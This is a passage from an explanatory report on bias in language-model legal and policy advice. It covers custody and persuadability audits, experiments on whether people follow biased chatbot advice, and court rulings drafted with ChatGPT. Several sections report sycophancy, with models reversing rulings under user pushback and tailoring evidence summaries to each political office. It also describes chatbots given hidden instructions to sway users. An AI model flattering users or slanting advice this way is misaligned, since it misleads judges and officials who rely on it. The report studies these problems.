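The largest gaps between groups come from family law. In *Gender Bias in LLMs*, Harašta, Vašina and colleagues (2026) gave four models a detailed divorce case and asked how the parents should divide the children's time under Czech law. They added one problem at a time to either parent, such as depression, heavy drinking or violence. The parents were named Adam and Eve in half the runs and Parent1 and Parent2 in the rest. Each of the 36 combinations ran 20 times on each model, and 2,494 of the 2,880 replies were usable.

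The table gives the average percentage of the children's time that each model assigned to the parent *with the problem*. The last column is the gap between the names minus the gap between the neutral labels, calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Adam | Eve | Parent1 | Parent2 | Eve's gain from the names, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 35.4 | 32.8 | 31.8 | about 5 |
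| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 48.9 | 31.7 | 34.5 | about 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 33.0 | 27.3 | 30.2 | about 5 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 40.7 | 38.5 | 41.6 | about 0 |

The subtraction is necessary because the parents differed in more than their names. Eve, like Parent2, had taken parental leave, earned less and came second in the file. A model could reasonably give more time to the parent who had stayed at home with the children, and Llama 3.3 gave that parent three points more whether or not the file used names. Harašta and colleagues write that Eve's share rose above the neutral baseline in all four models, but by their own averages it fell slightly in Llama 3.3. Even the neutral version may not be fully neutral, since a model may assume the parent who took leave is the mother.

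Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the most striking results. When Adam had been violent towards his partner, it gave him 27 per cent of the time, but when Eve had been violent towards hers, it gave her 68 per cent. The replies within each group varied by only about five points, so chance can't explain the 41-point gap. When the problem was repeated physical harm to the children, Adam received 8 per cent and Eve 67.

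These numbers are so extreme that they may reflect a recording error rather than a bias. With neutral labels, the model gave a violent Parent2 30 per cent, and Eve's 68 per cent is nearly the mirror image of that. For a parent who tightly controlled the children's social contacts, the figures were again nearly reversed, at 38 per cent for Parent2 and 60 per cent for Eve. We would expect this pattern if the model sometimes listed the mother's share first and the program credited it to the wrong parent. If so, most of the model's 15-point lean would disappear. The researchers generally didn't keep the full text of successful replies, so checking this would require running the test again.

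Harašta and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and report no significance tests. They also wrote the request as a member of the public might, and used mostly small, cheap models. The models' lean towards mothers does match practice in Czech courts, which gave sole custody to the mother in 64.5 per cent of cases in 2024, down from 86.6 per cent in 2012. A model that had learned to predict Czech rulings would favour mothers for that reason. This would make its forecasts more accurate for a parent who wants to know what to expect, but would make it a poor adviser to a judge, who must by law treat both parents alike.

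### Models that favour the better advocate

Some distortions in legal advice don't favour any fixed group. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how far a model's ruling depends on who argues the case. They used 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments between them. Twenty models or versions of models then acted as judges, each reading the facts and one argument from each side.

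Every advocate argued for both sides of every case. If a judge model's rulings depended only on the merits, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. Suttle and Lillis measured the departure from half as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of contests between them. If one advocate wins 75 times out of 100, p is 50/200, or 0.25.

Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won more than half the time before each of the 20 judges, with rates ranging from 58 to about 70 per cent. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, the strongest won 63 per cent of cases before the least persuadable judge and over 90 per cent before the most persuadable, a version of DeepSeek.

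Judges should be open to argument, so the ideal figure isn't zero. A better advocate may have found a point that the other missed. Suttle and Lillis tested this by giving some advocates a summary of the arguments from the real case. Those advocates beat otherwise identical ones in all eight match-ups, though mostly by small margins, so legal content accounts for at least part of the persuasion. Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments, but agreed on only 100. GPT-4o consistently persuaded the judge models least, yet neither graduate ranked it last.

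A model can also score low because it can't tell strong arguments from weak ones. This appears to be why GPT-5 nano, set to do minimal reasoning, seemed the hardest judge to persuade. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, its ruling changed in 58 per cent of cases.

Reversing the order changed between 11 and 58 per cent of rulings, depending on the judge, and eight of the 20 judges systematically favoured either the first party or the second. Some of these changes are noise, because a model may rule differently on the same file twice. Without any arguments to read, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a larger reasoning allowance gave its usual answer 97 per cent of the time, which implies that two runs would disagree in about 3 to 6 per cent of cases. Reversing the order changed 18 per cent of its rulings, so order seems to matter for that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro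 gave its usual answer about 90 per cent of the time, so repetition alone might explain the 11 per cent of its rulings that changed.

In a separate experiment that resembles a judge arguing with a chatbot, Suttle and Lillis had each model decide a case from the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling in 11 per cent of cases when the argument came in a new conversation, but in 55 per cent when it came as the user's reply to the model's first answer. GPT-5.1's rate fell from 17 per cent in a new conversation to 11 per cent in a reply, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at 10 per cent or below. Suttle and Lillis link the rise in the Claude models to sycophancy, the tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. A judge who argues with a model like this will often see it change its ruling, and could mistake that for independent support.

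A model with no built-in preference for any ethnic group can still treat groups unequally if its advice depends on how well each side is argued. If defendants from one minority more often have overworked lawyers or none, the advice will more often go against them. An audit that changes only the name in a case file will miss this effect because both defendants get the same brief. To detect it, the auditor has to vary the quality of the brief while keeping the name the same.

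### Whose office is asking

AlgorithmWatch found a similar problem with policy advice. It told an unnamed model that the user was preparing a hearing in the German parliament and had to answer two emails. One was from the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, and the other was from the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU. Both emails asked what the evidence on AI regulation "most strongly supports" and said that the office wanted to be evidence-based and acknowledge uncertainty. The reply to Esken's office concluded that the evidence favoured strong regulation, while the reply to Merz's office concluded that it favoured caution about sweeping regulation, both with medium confidence.

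Each office received an assessment that supported its position, whereas a model with a fixed political lean would have given both the same slanted answer. This may be harder to notice than a fixed lean, because an official has little reason to check a summary of the evidence that confirms the minister's position.

However, the views stated in the emails, rather than the party label, may have caused the reversal. In Esken's email, the office supported strong regulation, while in Merz's it worried about the burden on businesses. Because the prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient, the model might have followed these views even without the names. A test with four emails, pairing each politician with each view, would separate the two explanations, as the war-crimes experiment separated sympathy from precedent. AlgorithmWatch also reports that similar changes often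 had no such effect, and that the model sometimes pointed out that it was being asked to support a particular assumption.

Its second example is a cleaner comparison because only the argument's source changes. A model rated the strength of an argument for nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1. The rating was 0.78 when the argument came from an economic institute at a Swiss university and 0.58 when it came from the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power. The model's stated reason was that such a group was unlikely to hold this view. Many people would instead find an argument more convincing when it comes from somebody who usually opposes it. In court, a model that rates arguments this way might give less weight to a police officer's evidence for the defence, or to a party's admission against its own interest, although lawyers often regard such evidence as especially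 strong.

A fixed political lean in legal advice would have to show up across many cases. Suttle and Lillis's results do not rule one out. The judge model significantly favoured one party, whoever argued the case, in 40 to 93 per cent of the 15 appeals, depending on which model judged and how they had prompted the advocates. These preferences could be reasonable views of the law, since the real judges had also split, or they could follow political lines. Suttle and Lillis did not sort the outcomes by political direction, and 15 cases would be too few to show which explanation is right.

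An auditor could test for a political lean by keeping the conduct and the law the same while changing the political cause. For example, a case file might describe protesters who blocked the entrance to a building and ignored a police order to move. In one version they oppose abortion and the building is a clinic, and in the other they oppose a war and the building is an army recruitment office. The auditor would have to choose a jurisdiction where no special law protects either building, since a difference in the law would justify different advice. If the model recommended heavier fines for one group across many such pairs, with the versions presented in both orders and worded in several ways, that would be good evidence of a political bias in its advice on that kind of case.

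## Testing whether decision-makers follow biased advice

A matched-pair audit can show that a model recommends jail more often for one group, but a judge may ignore the recommendation. Measuring how often judges ignore it requires an experiment on people. Researchers have run several with members of the public, a few with law students and very few with judges. Most of the experiments with judges tested numerical risk scores, which are older and simpler than language models.

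### How to calculate adherence

Suppose an experimenter invents a set of bail files, half with minority names and half with majority names, that match in every other respect. The experimenter randomly assigns judges to three groups, and every group decides the same files. The first group gets no advice. The second gets neutral advice, which recommends jail equally often for both sets of names. The third gets biased advice, which recommends jail for 60 per cent of the minority defendants and 40 per cent of the majority defendants. Invented files have an advantage over real ones because the experimenter can settle in advance which outcome the law supports, which is often unclear in real cases, as *Silicon Formalism* (2026) points out.

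These are invented results:

| Advice | Minority defendants jailed | Majority defendants jailed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 30% | 3 points |
| Neutral | 39% | 37% | 2 points |
| Biased | 42% | 33% | 9 points |

The bias in the advice widened the gap in decisions by seven points, from two to nine. Since the gap in the advice itself was 20 points, adherence is

(9 − 2) / 20 = 0.35

In about 35 per cent of cases, the judges did what the advice recommended, whatever they would have decided alone. Simply counting how often they agreed with the advice would give a much higher figure, because it would include cases where they would have made the same decision anyway. The calculation assumes that no judge does the opposite of what the model recommends and that judges follow advice equally often for both groups.

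If *a* is adherence, the same assumptions give a general rule:

gap in decisions = *a* × gap in advice + (1 − *a*) × gap without advice

A model with a six-point gap would produce a gap in decisions of 0.35 × 6 + 0.65 × 3, or about four points, only one more than the judges produced by themselves. A model with a gap below three points would narrow the gap in these judges' decisions.

The experiment includes a group given neutral advice partly to detect selective adherence. If judges accept "jail" more readily when the defendant belongs to the minority, even neutral advice will widen the gap between minority and majority defendants. Researchers who compared only biased advice with no advice would wrongly attribute that widening to the model's bias.

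### Experiments with deliberately biased advice

For *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats in the United States. Each participant used a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Hidden instructions made the chatbot liberal for some participants, conservative for others and neutral for the rest. None of the participants knew that it might be biased.

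In one task, participants played a mayor dividing leftover money among four services. They proposed a split, received the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and then made a final decision. The table shows how each service's share of the budget changed, in percentage points, when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Service | Democrats, conservative chatbot | Republicans, liberal chatbot |
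|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 (−9.0 to −2.4) | +5.0 (2.6 to 7.4) |
| Welfare | −2.7 (−4.7 to −0.8) | +3.4 (1.7 to 5.2) |
| Public safety | +3.0 (0.8 to 5.2) | −6.6 (−9.3 to −3.9) |
| Veterans | +5.5 (3.0 to 8.0) | −1.8 (−4.4 to 0.7) |

On average, each group moved about 8 per cent of the budget towards the services that the other party tends to favour. People did not resist a chatbot that favoured the other party, although selective adherence would have made them do so.

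The other task concerned obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative chatbot roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift in opinion, compared with the neutral one. The liberal chatbot had no extra effect on those topics, because the neutral one had already moved both parties in a liberal direction. A model that its makers regard as neutral can therefore influence people, which is another reason to include a group that gets no advice. Fisher and colleagues had no such group and used participants' earlier answers as the baseline.

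The hidden instructions told the chatbot which side to take on particular topics, which is a much cruder bias than an audit would usually find. The experiment shows that a model set up to move people can do so in a short conversation, but not how far an ordinary model's milder lean would move them.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues, in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), studied hiring, where adherence to advice is easier to calculate. Their 528 American participants each had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Two were white men, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men with equally good résumés, and one was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to favour one race. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them set the bias exactly.

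For well-paid jobs, participants without advice favoured the white candidates 49.3 per cent of the time. They did so 90.4 per cent of the time when the advice recommended only white candidates, and 9.3 per cent when it recommended only the other candidates. A 100-point change in the advice therefore changed the choices by 81.1 points, so adherence was about 81 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for low-paid jobs. Wilson and colleagues also tested a more realistic bias, based on how three real models had ranked résumés. For well-paid jobs, that advice favoured white candidates about 74 per cent of the time, and participants favoured them 75 per cent of the time.

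This is close to the highest adherence anyone could expect, because the qualified candidates were equally good by design and participants lost nothing by following the advice. They also had little time and no responsibility for the outcome. A bail file, by contrast, usually contains reasons to prefer one decision. The result is therefore most relevant to officials who must choose quickly among similarly qualified applicants, and to judges deciding their closest cases.

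### Whether knowledge or suspicion protects people

About 54 per cent of the participants who used one of Fisher and colleagues' biased chatbots recognised the bias. They shifted about as much as those who hadn't noticed it. This doesn't prove that awareness is useless, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference, and people who shifted a lot may have been more or less likely to notice the bias.

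Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected by the model's bias in one comparison, on Democrats' opinions about conservative topics. Two of the budget comparisons showed weak signs of the same pattern. Fisher and colleagues suggest that education about AI might reduce the effect, but they looked at about a dozen comparisons, and chance could produce one or two such results. They also didn't assign anyone to learn about AI, so participants who knew more may have differed in other ways.

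In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants' familiarity with AI in hiring and their experience of hiring made no detectable difference. Even participants who rated the advice as poor followed it. When the advice recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6 per cent less likely to favour white candidates than they were without advice.

Some participants first took an implicit association test, a sorting exercise sometimes used in workplace training, which measured how quickly they linked racial groups with high or low status. They chose candidates who went against the stereotype about 13 per cent more often than participants who hadn't taken the test, though none of the individual comparisons behind this figure was statistically significant. The increase appeared across all conditions, including those without advice, so the test may have reduced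 people's own stereotyping without making them more sceptical of the AI.

Neither experiment tested a plain warning that the advice was biased, and the results give a court little reason to trust such a warning on its software.

### Ordinary chatbots as advisers

Two experiments from 2026 used chatbots more naturally. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, others discussed it with another participant, and the rest decided alone. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

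When the researchers asked ChatGPT-5.5 to make the decision itself, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Its strong preference for giving had largely disappeared from its advice, so participants had little chance to follow it. The model's own decisions were therefore a poor guide to how much it would encourage other people to give.

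Average donations were £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice. None of the differences was statistically significant, although the results are compatible with ChatGPT having reduced donations by as much as £10. Participants rated ChatGPT much more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers. Since these ratings came with no detectable change in donations, such ratings can't substitute for measuring whether people follow advice.

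ChatGPT affirmed what participants were already inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 per cent. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a similar tendency in an experiment with 1,500 people across 30 tasks, from investing money to judging public policies. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's initial leaning than one that opposed it.

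Any test on judges is complicated by the model's tendency to adapt its advice to the judge's view. If a judge says they are inclined to jail the defendant and the model then supplies reasons for jail, the two will agree, but the judge's view has shaped the advice. The result would look like selective adherence, in which judges follow advice only when it matches their own view, even if this judge accepted everything the model wrote. To separate selective adherence from the judge's influence on the advice, the experimenter should record each judge's view before the conversation and keep the model's recommendation fixed for some of the judges.

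A fixed recommendation can change behaviour. Maier and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest, whether a person or an AI had written it.

### Experiments with legally trained people

Few experiments have tested how legally trained people use language models, and those described here measured speed and quality, not the effect of a planted bias. The experiment closest to court work comes from *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). A default judgment is a ruling against somebody who never responded to the claim. The researchers gave 66 law students real debt cases from Los Angeles and asked them to check each against seven legal requirements, such as whether the creditor had sued in time. The students did half of the reviews with an assistant built on GPT-4.1, which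 recommended an answer and quoted the relevant lines from the file.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some that students working alone had avoided.

That record is encouraging for factual errors, which students can check against the quoted lines, but those checks can miss a value bias. The assistant's accuracy also barely changed when the researchers gave defendants names associated with different races and sexes, so the students had almost no racial or sex bias to follow or resist.

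In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI-generated highlighting, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time students needed by about 30 per cent, summaries alone did not change it, and neither affected the measured quality of their work. Worledge and colleagues describe two more experiments. In one, 59 law students drafted documents with GPT-4, and in the other, four software lawyers checked compliance with dataset licences. The Pakistani trial by Mehmood and colleagues was far larger, but it compared judges with and without an assistant rather than judges using biased and neutral assistants.

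There is very little direct evidence on whether judges, lawyers or civil servants follow the advice of a biased language model. Estimates have to rely on studies of members of the public who used biased models and of professionals who used older tools.

### What happened with older tools

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge more accurately if they decide before seeing an AI system's rating. They asked 150 members of the public in Spain to judge three defendants from witness statements. A fictitious AI system rated each defendant's probability of guilt and was wrong about one of them. Among participants who judged that defendant before seeing the rating, 66.2 per cent were right, compared with 36.8 per cent of those who saw the rating first.

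Judging before seeing the rating gave little lasting protection. When the group that judged first then saw the rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43.2 per cent gave the right answer, not significantly better than the other group's 34.2 per cent at the same step. Only 25 of the 150 participants adopted the wrong rating outright, but many of the others moved to "medium", which was also wrong. A test that counts only full agreement with the machine would have missed most of the rating's effect.

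In a second experiment, 260 people rated guilt on a scale from 0 to 100. When the evidence pointed to innocence, the average rating was 18.1 among those who judged before seeing the AI's rating and 28.2 among those who had already seen a wrong one. When the evidence pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8. A shift of about ten points would change few verdicts in cases this clear, but it could change the verdict in a close case.

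Selective adherence also appeared in research on older tools. A 2022 paper by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc examined it, along with automation bias, in public-sector decisions. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants followed an algorithm more when it rated Black defendants as high-risk or white defendants as low-risk. That finding conflicts with the results for biased chatbots and hiring advice, where people followed advice that went against their party or common stereotypes. The tasks differed too much to tell why the results conflict.

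Official figures on agreement are hard to interpret. Agudo and colleagues report that officials in Catalonia disagreed with RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners will reoffend, only 3.2 per cent of the time. Nobody knows how often the officials would have reached the same rating without the tool, so the low rate suggests automation bias but doesn't prove it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that compared bail decisions made with and without advice based on the Public Safety Assessment. The assessment uses age and criminal history to score the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or for release without payment. The researchers calculated a recommendation in every case but randomly chose the cases in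 which the judge would see it.

The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5 per cent of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9 per cent when the judge did not, so seeing it raised agreement by only 5.6 points. Disagreement fell from 30.1 to 24.5 per cent, which means the judges followed the recommendation in about 19 per cent of the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed with it. The published margin of error for that share allows anything from about 6 to 32 per cent. The same calculation for Wilson and colleagues' well-paid jobs gives 81 per cent.

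In Dane County, recommendations shifted bail decisions in both directions, and the overall rate of cash bail stayed at about 25 per cent. Among cases with a recommendation for cash bail, showing it to the decision-maker raised the share of defendants who received cash bail from 43 to 52 per cent. Among cases with a recommendation for release, showing it lowered that share from 15 to 11 per cent. If a tool had recommended cash bail more often for one ethnic group, a check on the overall rate could have missed the harm.

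Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on risk scores in criminal courts and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on decisions. Judges often override the scores, and they found no sign of over-reliance in the research. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the Dane County trial as a null result because showing judges the scores did not change how often they made mistakes about reoffending. They write that judges with access to the scores followed them 70 per cent of the time. That is slightly below the figure in the trial's data, and most of the agreement would have occurred without the scores.

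Another randomised trial, in Polk County, Iowa, found a larger change. Nielsen and colleagues reported that access to the same assessment led to more releases without payment and more high cash bonds. The effect still looks modest across the evidence as a whole, but it seems to vary between courts.

The review also describes evidence from Virginia, where judges departed from a sentencing tool's advice in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences. The evidence is observational, so differences between the cases could explain part of the pattern. If the judges' own bias was the cause, even-handed advice did not remove that bias.

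### Why written reasons may work differently from a score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out tools that generate documents, so their conclusion doesn't apply directly to language models. Unlike a risk score, which is just a number, a language model can give the judge a paragraph that mentions a defendant's missed court date first and steady job last, and explains why the law supports jail. The judge can also copy that paragraph into the order, so agreeing takes less work than disagreeing.

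The biased chatbots in Fisher and colleagues' budget task influenced participants largely by selecting which considerations to emphasise. The conservative version stressed safety and the liberal one fairness, but all three versions of the chatbot used similar persuasive techniques, such as appeals to values and to authority.

A judge can see when an argument relies on an irrelevant fact, but can't see what went into a score. Worledge and colleagues cite several studies in which free-form explanations made people more likely to accept incorrect recommendations, and others in which explanations that people could check against evidence made them less likely to. The format of an explanation may therefore matter more than whether one is given.

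In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose how to invest a pension and then received an AI recommendation, with or without a written rationale. Final choices were slightly closer to the recommendation when it came with a rationale, but the difference could be due to chance. Participants who started far from the recommendation mostly ended far from it. These results may not apply to judges, because a pension choice depends on personal taste for risk and doesn't have to be justified to an appeals court.

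To isolate the effect of the writing, an experimenter would give one group of judges a recommendation alone, a second group a recommendation with a free-form argument, and a third group a recommendation with quotations from the file. In each group, half the judges would be advised to jail the defendant and half to release. If adherence were 20 per cent for the bare recommendation and 40 per cent with the argument, the risk-score research would understate the influence of language models by half.

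### Whether results from the public apply to judges

Agudo and colleagues used members of the public partly because Green and Chen had found that laypeople and professionals behaved alike. Other evidence suggests caution about substituting one group for the other. In an earlier experiment using the war-crimes appeal that Posner and Saran gave to GPT-4o, sympathy for the defendant influenced professional judges but not law students. Testing only students would have led to the wrong conclusion that judges ignore sympathy. The experiment tested responses to a defendant rather than to advice, but it shows that legal experience doesn't always make people less susceptible to irrelevant influences.

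Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that experiments with judges have also found anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. A model that proposes a sentence supplies such a number. The reviewers also cite a 1975 study in which judges claimed to weigh many factors when setting bail but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. The fact that judges often override risk scores therefore doesn't show that they resist advice in general. They may trust a familiar colleague more than a new tool, and that could change as they get used to the tool.

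Working conditions in experiments also differ from those in courts. The students who reviewed debt cases had ten minutes for each and a checklist of requirements, while court staff in Los Angeles spend about four minutes on a case. The court had granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects that should have prevented judgment. Students working without AI rejected most of the cases with defects that serious. People in experiments may therefore check a model's advice more carefully than a busy court would.

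Having to give reasons could make judges less likely to follow a model's advice, because they may examine it more closely if they have to defend the decision. It could also make them more likely to follow the advice, because they can have the model write the defence. The judges in the war-crimes experiment gave reasons and were still swayed by an irrelevant factor, so the duty to give reasons is not enough to remove such an influence.

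A direct test would randomly assign some judges to write their own reasons before they see the advice, and compare their adherence with that of the other judges. The main obstacle is recruiting enough judges. Suppose adherence is 19 per cent, as in Dane County, and judges jail about 40 per cent of defendants. If each judge decides one file, an experimenter would need about 105 judges who receive a recommendation to jail and 105 who receive one to release, just to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that advice affects decisions at all. That total of about 210 is nearly twice the 112 federal judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues' five-minute survey.

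Detecting whether written reasons cut adherence in half would take about 16 times as many judges, roughly 3,300, which is nearly twice the number of active federal judges on the survey's list. If each judge decided ten files, the study would need far fewer judges, but still more than a tenth as many, because one judge's decisions tend to resemble each other.

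## Tracing single decisions back to a model

Anyone who suspects that a language model changed a particular decision has to work backwards from the result. Four questions need answers:

1. Is there a record that somebody used a model?
2. Did the model's output bear on the result?
3. Would the result have been different without it?
4. If the output was faulty, was the cause a factual error, the user's instruction or the model's own value bias?

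A model's output bears on a decision if it concerns something the decision depends on and reaches the decision-maker early enough to influence it. A quotation from a chatbot doesn't show that both conditions were met. In the American appeal about the danger of a hot car, the majority and the dissent both relied on ChatGPT queries and still disagreed.

The third question is usually the hardest to answer. The best evidence is a corrected version of the ruling, or a ruling on the same dispute by a court that did not use a model.

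An investigator who has the prompt can resubmit it with a neutral request to see whether the original instruction caused the fault. The investigator can then change the group named in the file and resubmit the prompt to check for a value bias.

### A Colombian judge's four questions

On 30 January 2023 a Colombian judge ruled on an appeal about an autistic boy whose health insurer charged fees for his therapy. The judge upheld a lower court's order exempting the boy, then announced the use of AI to "extend the arguments" for the decision and copied in four questions with ChatGPT's answers. *Sentencia T-323 de 2024* (Corte Constitucional de Colombia, 2024), the Constitutional Court's review of the case, reproduces them. The judge asked whether autistic minors are exempt from the fees, whether courts should grant such claims, whether the fees are a barrier to care, and whether the Constitutional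 Court had ruled favourably in similar cases. ChatGPT answered yes to all but the second, where it said a court would probably grant the claim if the fees were harming the child's right to health.

Asking ChatGPT the second question, whether to grant the claim, is plainly substantive delegation. But the judge testified to having decided before consulting ChatGPT, and the Constitutional Court accepted this. The Court noted that the judge had set out the legal rules, the precedent and the conclusion before turning to the chatbot. That is weak evidence, since a judge can write up reasons in any order.

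There is much stronger evidence that the result would have been the same without the chatbot. The lower court had exempted the boy nearly eight weeks earlier, with no sign that it used one. In August 2024 the Constitutional Court also exempted him, and ordered the insurer to pay for more of his transport than either earlier court had required.

ChatGPT attributed the exemption to a 2015 law, but the Constitutional Court based it on laws from 2011 and 2013 and a 2022 decree. The judge had also asked ChatGPT whether earlier rulings were favourable, but not whether any were unfavourable. The Court found that the judge had not fully met the requirements of transparency and responsibility, but it left the ruling valid.

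Judges in Santa Cruz, Bolivia, went further in April 2023 and had ChatGPT answer questions during a hearing about three journalists and images of a woman. According to Bolivian Thoughts' *Without considering the printing law, 3 journalists are tried in criminal proceedings* (2023), ChatGPT answered that the court could order the images removed if it found this necessary to protect her rights. This left the judges to decide whether removal was necessary.

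### Two American orders, withdrawn and replaced

In July 2025 the federal judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the company's lawyer had found misstated case outcomes and invented quotations in the opinion. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Neals (2025) explained that a law student working as an intern had used ChatGPT for research, without permission and without telling anyone. The court had published an early draft by mistake.

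The replacement opinion partly answers the third question. Judge Neals had refused to dismiss the lawsuit in the first opinion, and he refused again in the corrected one, which the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey (2025) issued on 19 August. But the same judge wrote both, and changing the result would have meant admitting a much more serious mistake. A ruling from a judge who had seen neither version would have been a better comparison. It may be more telling that the company's lawyer, who had strong reason to exploit the errors, did not ask Neals to reconsider the result.

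The other order concerned a politically contested subject, a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools. The federal judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked the law on 20 July 2025, as Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* describes. Wingate (2025) later wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public documents from the case. Clarke County Tribune's *Senate Judiciary Chairman wants answers over Wingate's alleged use of AI* reports that both sides noticed errors in the order and that Wingate replaced it within three days. In his view, the mistakes did not affect the core legal reasoning or the judgment on the merits. He knows more than any outsider about how the order came about, but he is hardly neutral about his own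 ruling.

The two orders between them misquoted state law, named people who had no part in the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. These are all factual errors that the parties could check against the law or the case file.

A political slant in the Mississippi order would have been much harder to catch than its errors, since it could come from selection and emphasis alone. The faulty order is still available as an exhibit to a later motion, so anyone can compare it with the replacement. The comparison would show which errors Wingate corrected, but not any slant that both versions share.

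### A chatbot's phrase in an Argentine judgment

In June 2025 a judge in Esquel, in the Argentine province of Chubut, sentenced a man to two and a half years in prison for robbery. The judgment contained a line in Spanish, just above section IV, that means "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". In Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), three appeal judges annulled the conviction and ordered a new trial. The defence had appealed on other grounds, and the appeal judges noticed the line themselves. They could not tell which tool the trial judge had used, or what the judge had asked it to do.

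In Section IV, the judge rejected the defence's objections to the two most important pieces of evidence: footage from nearby security cameras and an expert's comparison of the man in the footage with the defendant. The appeal judges thought the trial judge had probably delegated this decision to the chatbot. But "re-edited" could also mean that the judge wrote the section and had the chatbot tidy it, which would be much more innocent. The judge at the preliminary stage had already rejected objections to the same evidence, which is some reason to expect the same ruling without a chatbot.

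On 13 March 2026 the province's highest court, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut, reversed the annulment in *Prov. del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*. The court held that annulment requires concrete harm to a party or a substantial violation of a constitutional guarantee, and that being unable to reconstruct how a judge wrote a ruling proves neither. It also held that appeal courts should review the reasons a judge gives, and that a judge does not have to account for the materials behind them. It sent the case back for a new panel to decide the defence's original appeal.

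In 2026, a criminal appeal court in Morón, near Buenos Aires, took a similar approach to a lawyer's filing. Diario Judicial's *Noticias del día* (2026) reports that the lawyer had used generative AI to write an appeal and left parts of the conversation with the AI in the text. The court held that using AI is not in itself a ground for annulment, and that the consequences depend on the quality of the arguments and whether anyone suffered harm.

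This approach makes sense for courts, which would otherwise have to reopen sound rulings because of how they were drafted. But it offers little protection against a value bias, because a biased decision can come with adequate reasons, as the human judges' decisions did in the war-crimes experiment.

The Esquel case file contained information that could trigger an ethnic bias. The defence lawyer had argued that a physical resemblance proved little because 43 per cent of local people, like the defendant, were descended from the Mapuche, an indigenous people. Section IV mostly dealt with procedure, such as missing records of how police obtained the footage, which leaves less room for bias than a passage about the resemblance. Nobody can test for such a bias without the judge's prompt.

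### Humanities grants and the word "DEI"

The best-documented government case concerns the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a US federal agency that funds research and public projects. In April 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body created by President Trump, ended more than 1,400 NEH grants worth over $100 million. A federal judge in New York ruled that the terminations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*).

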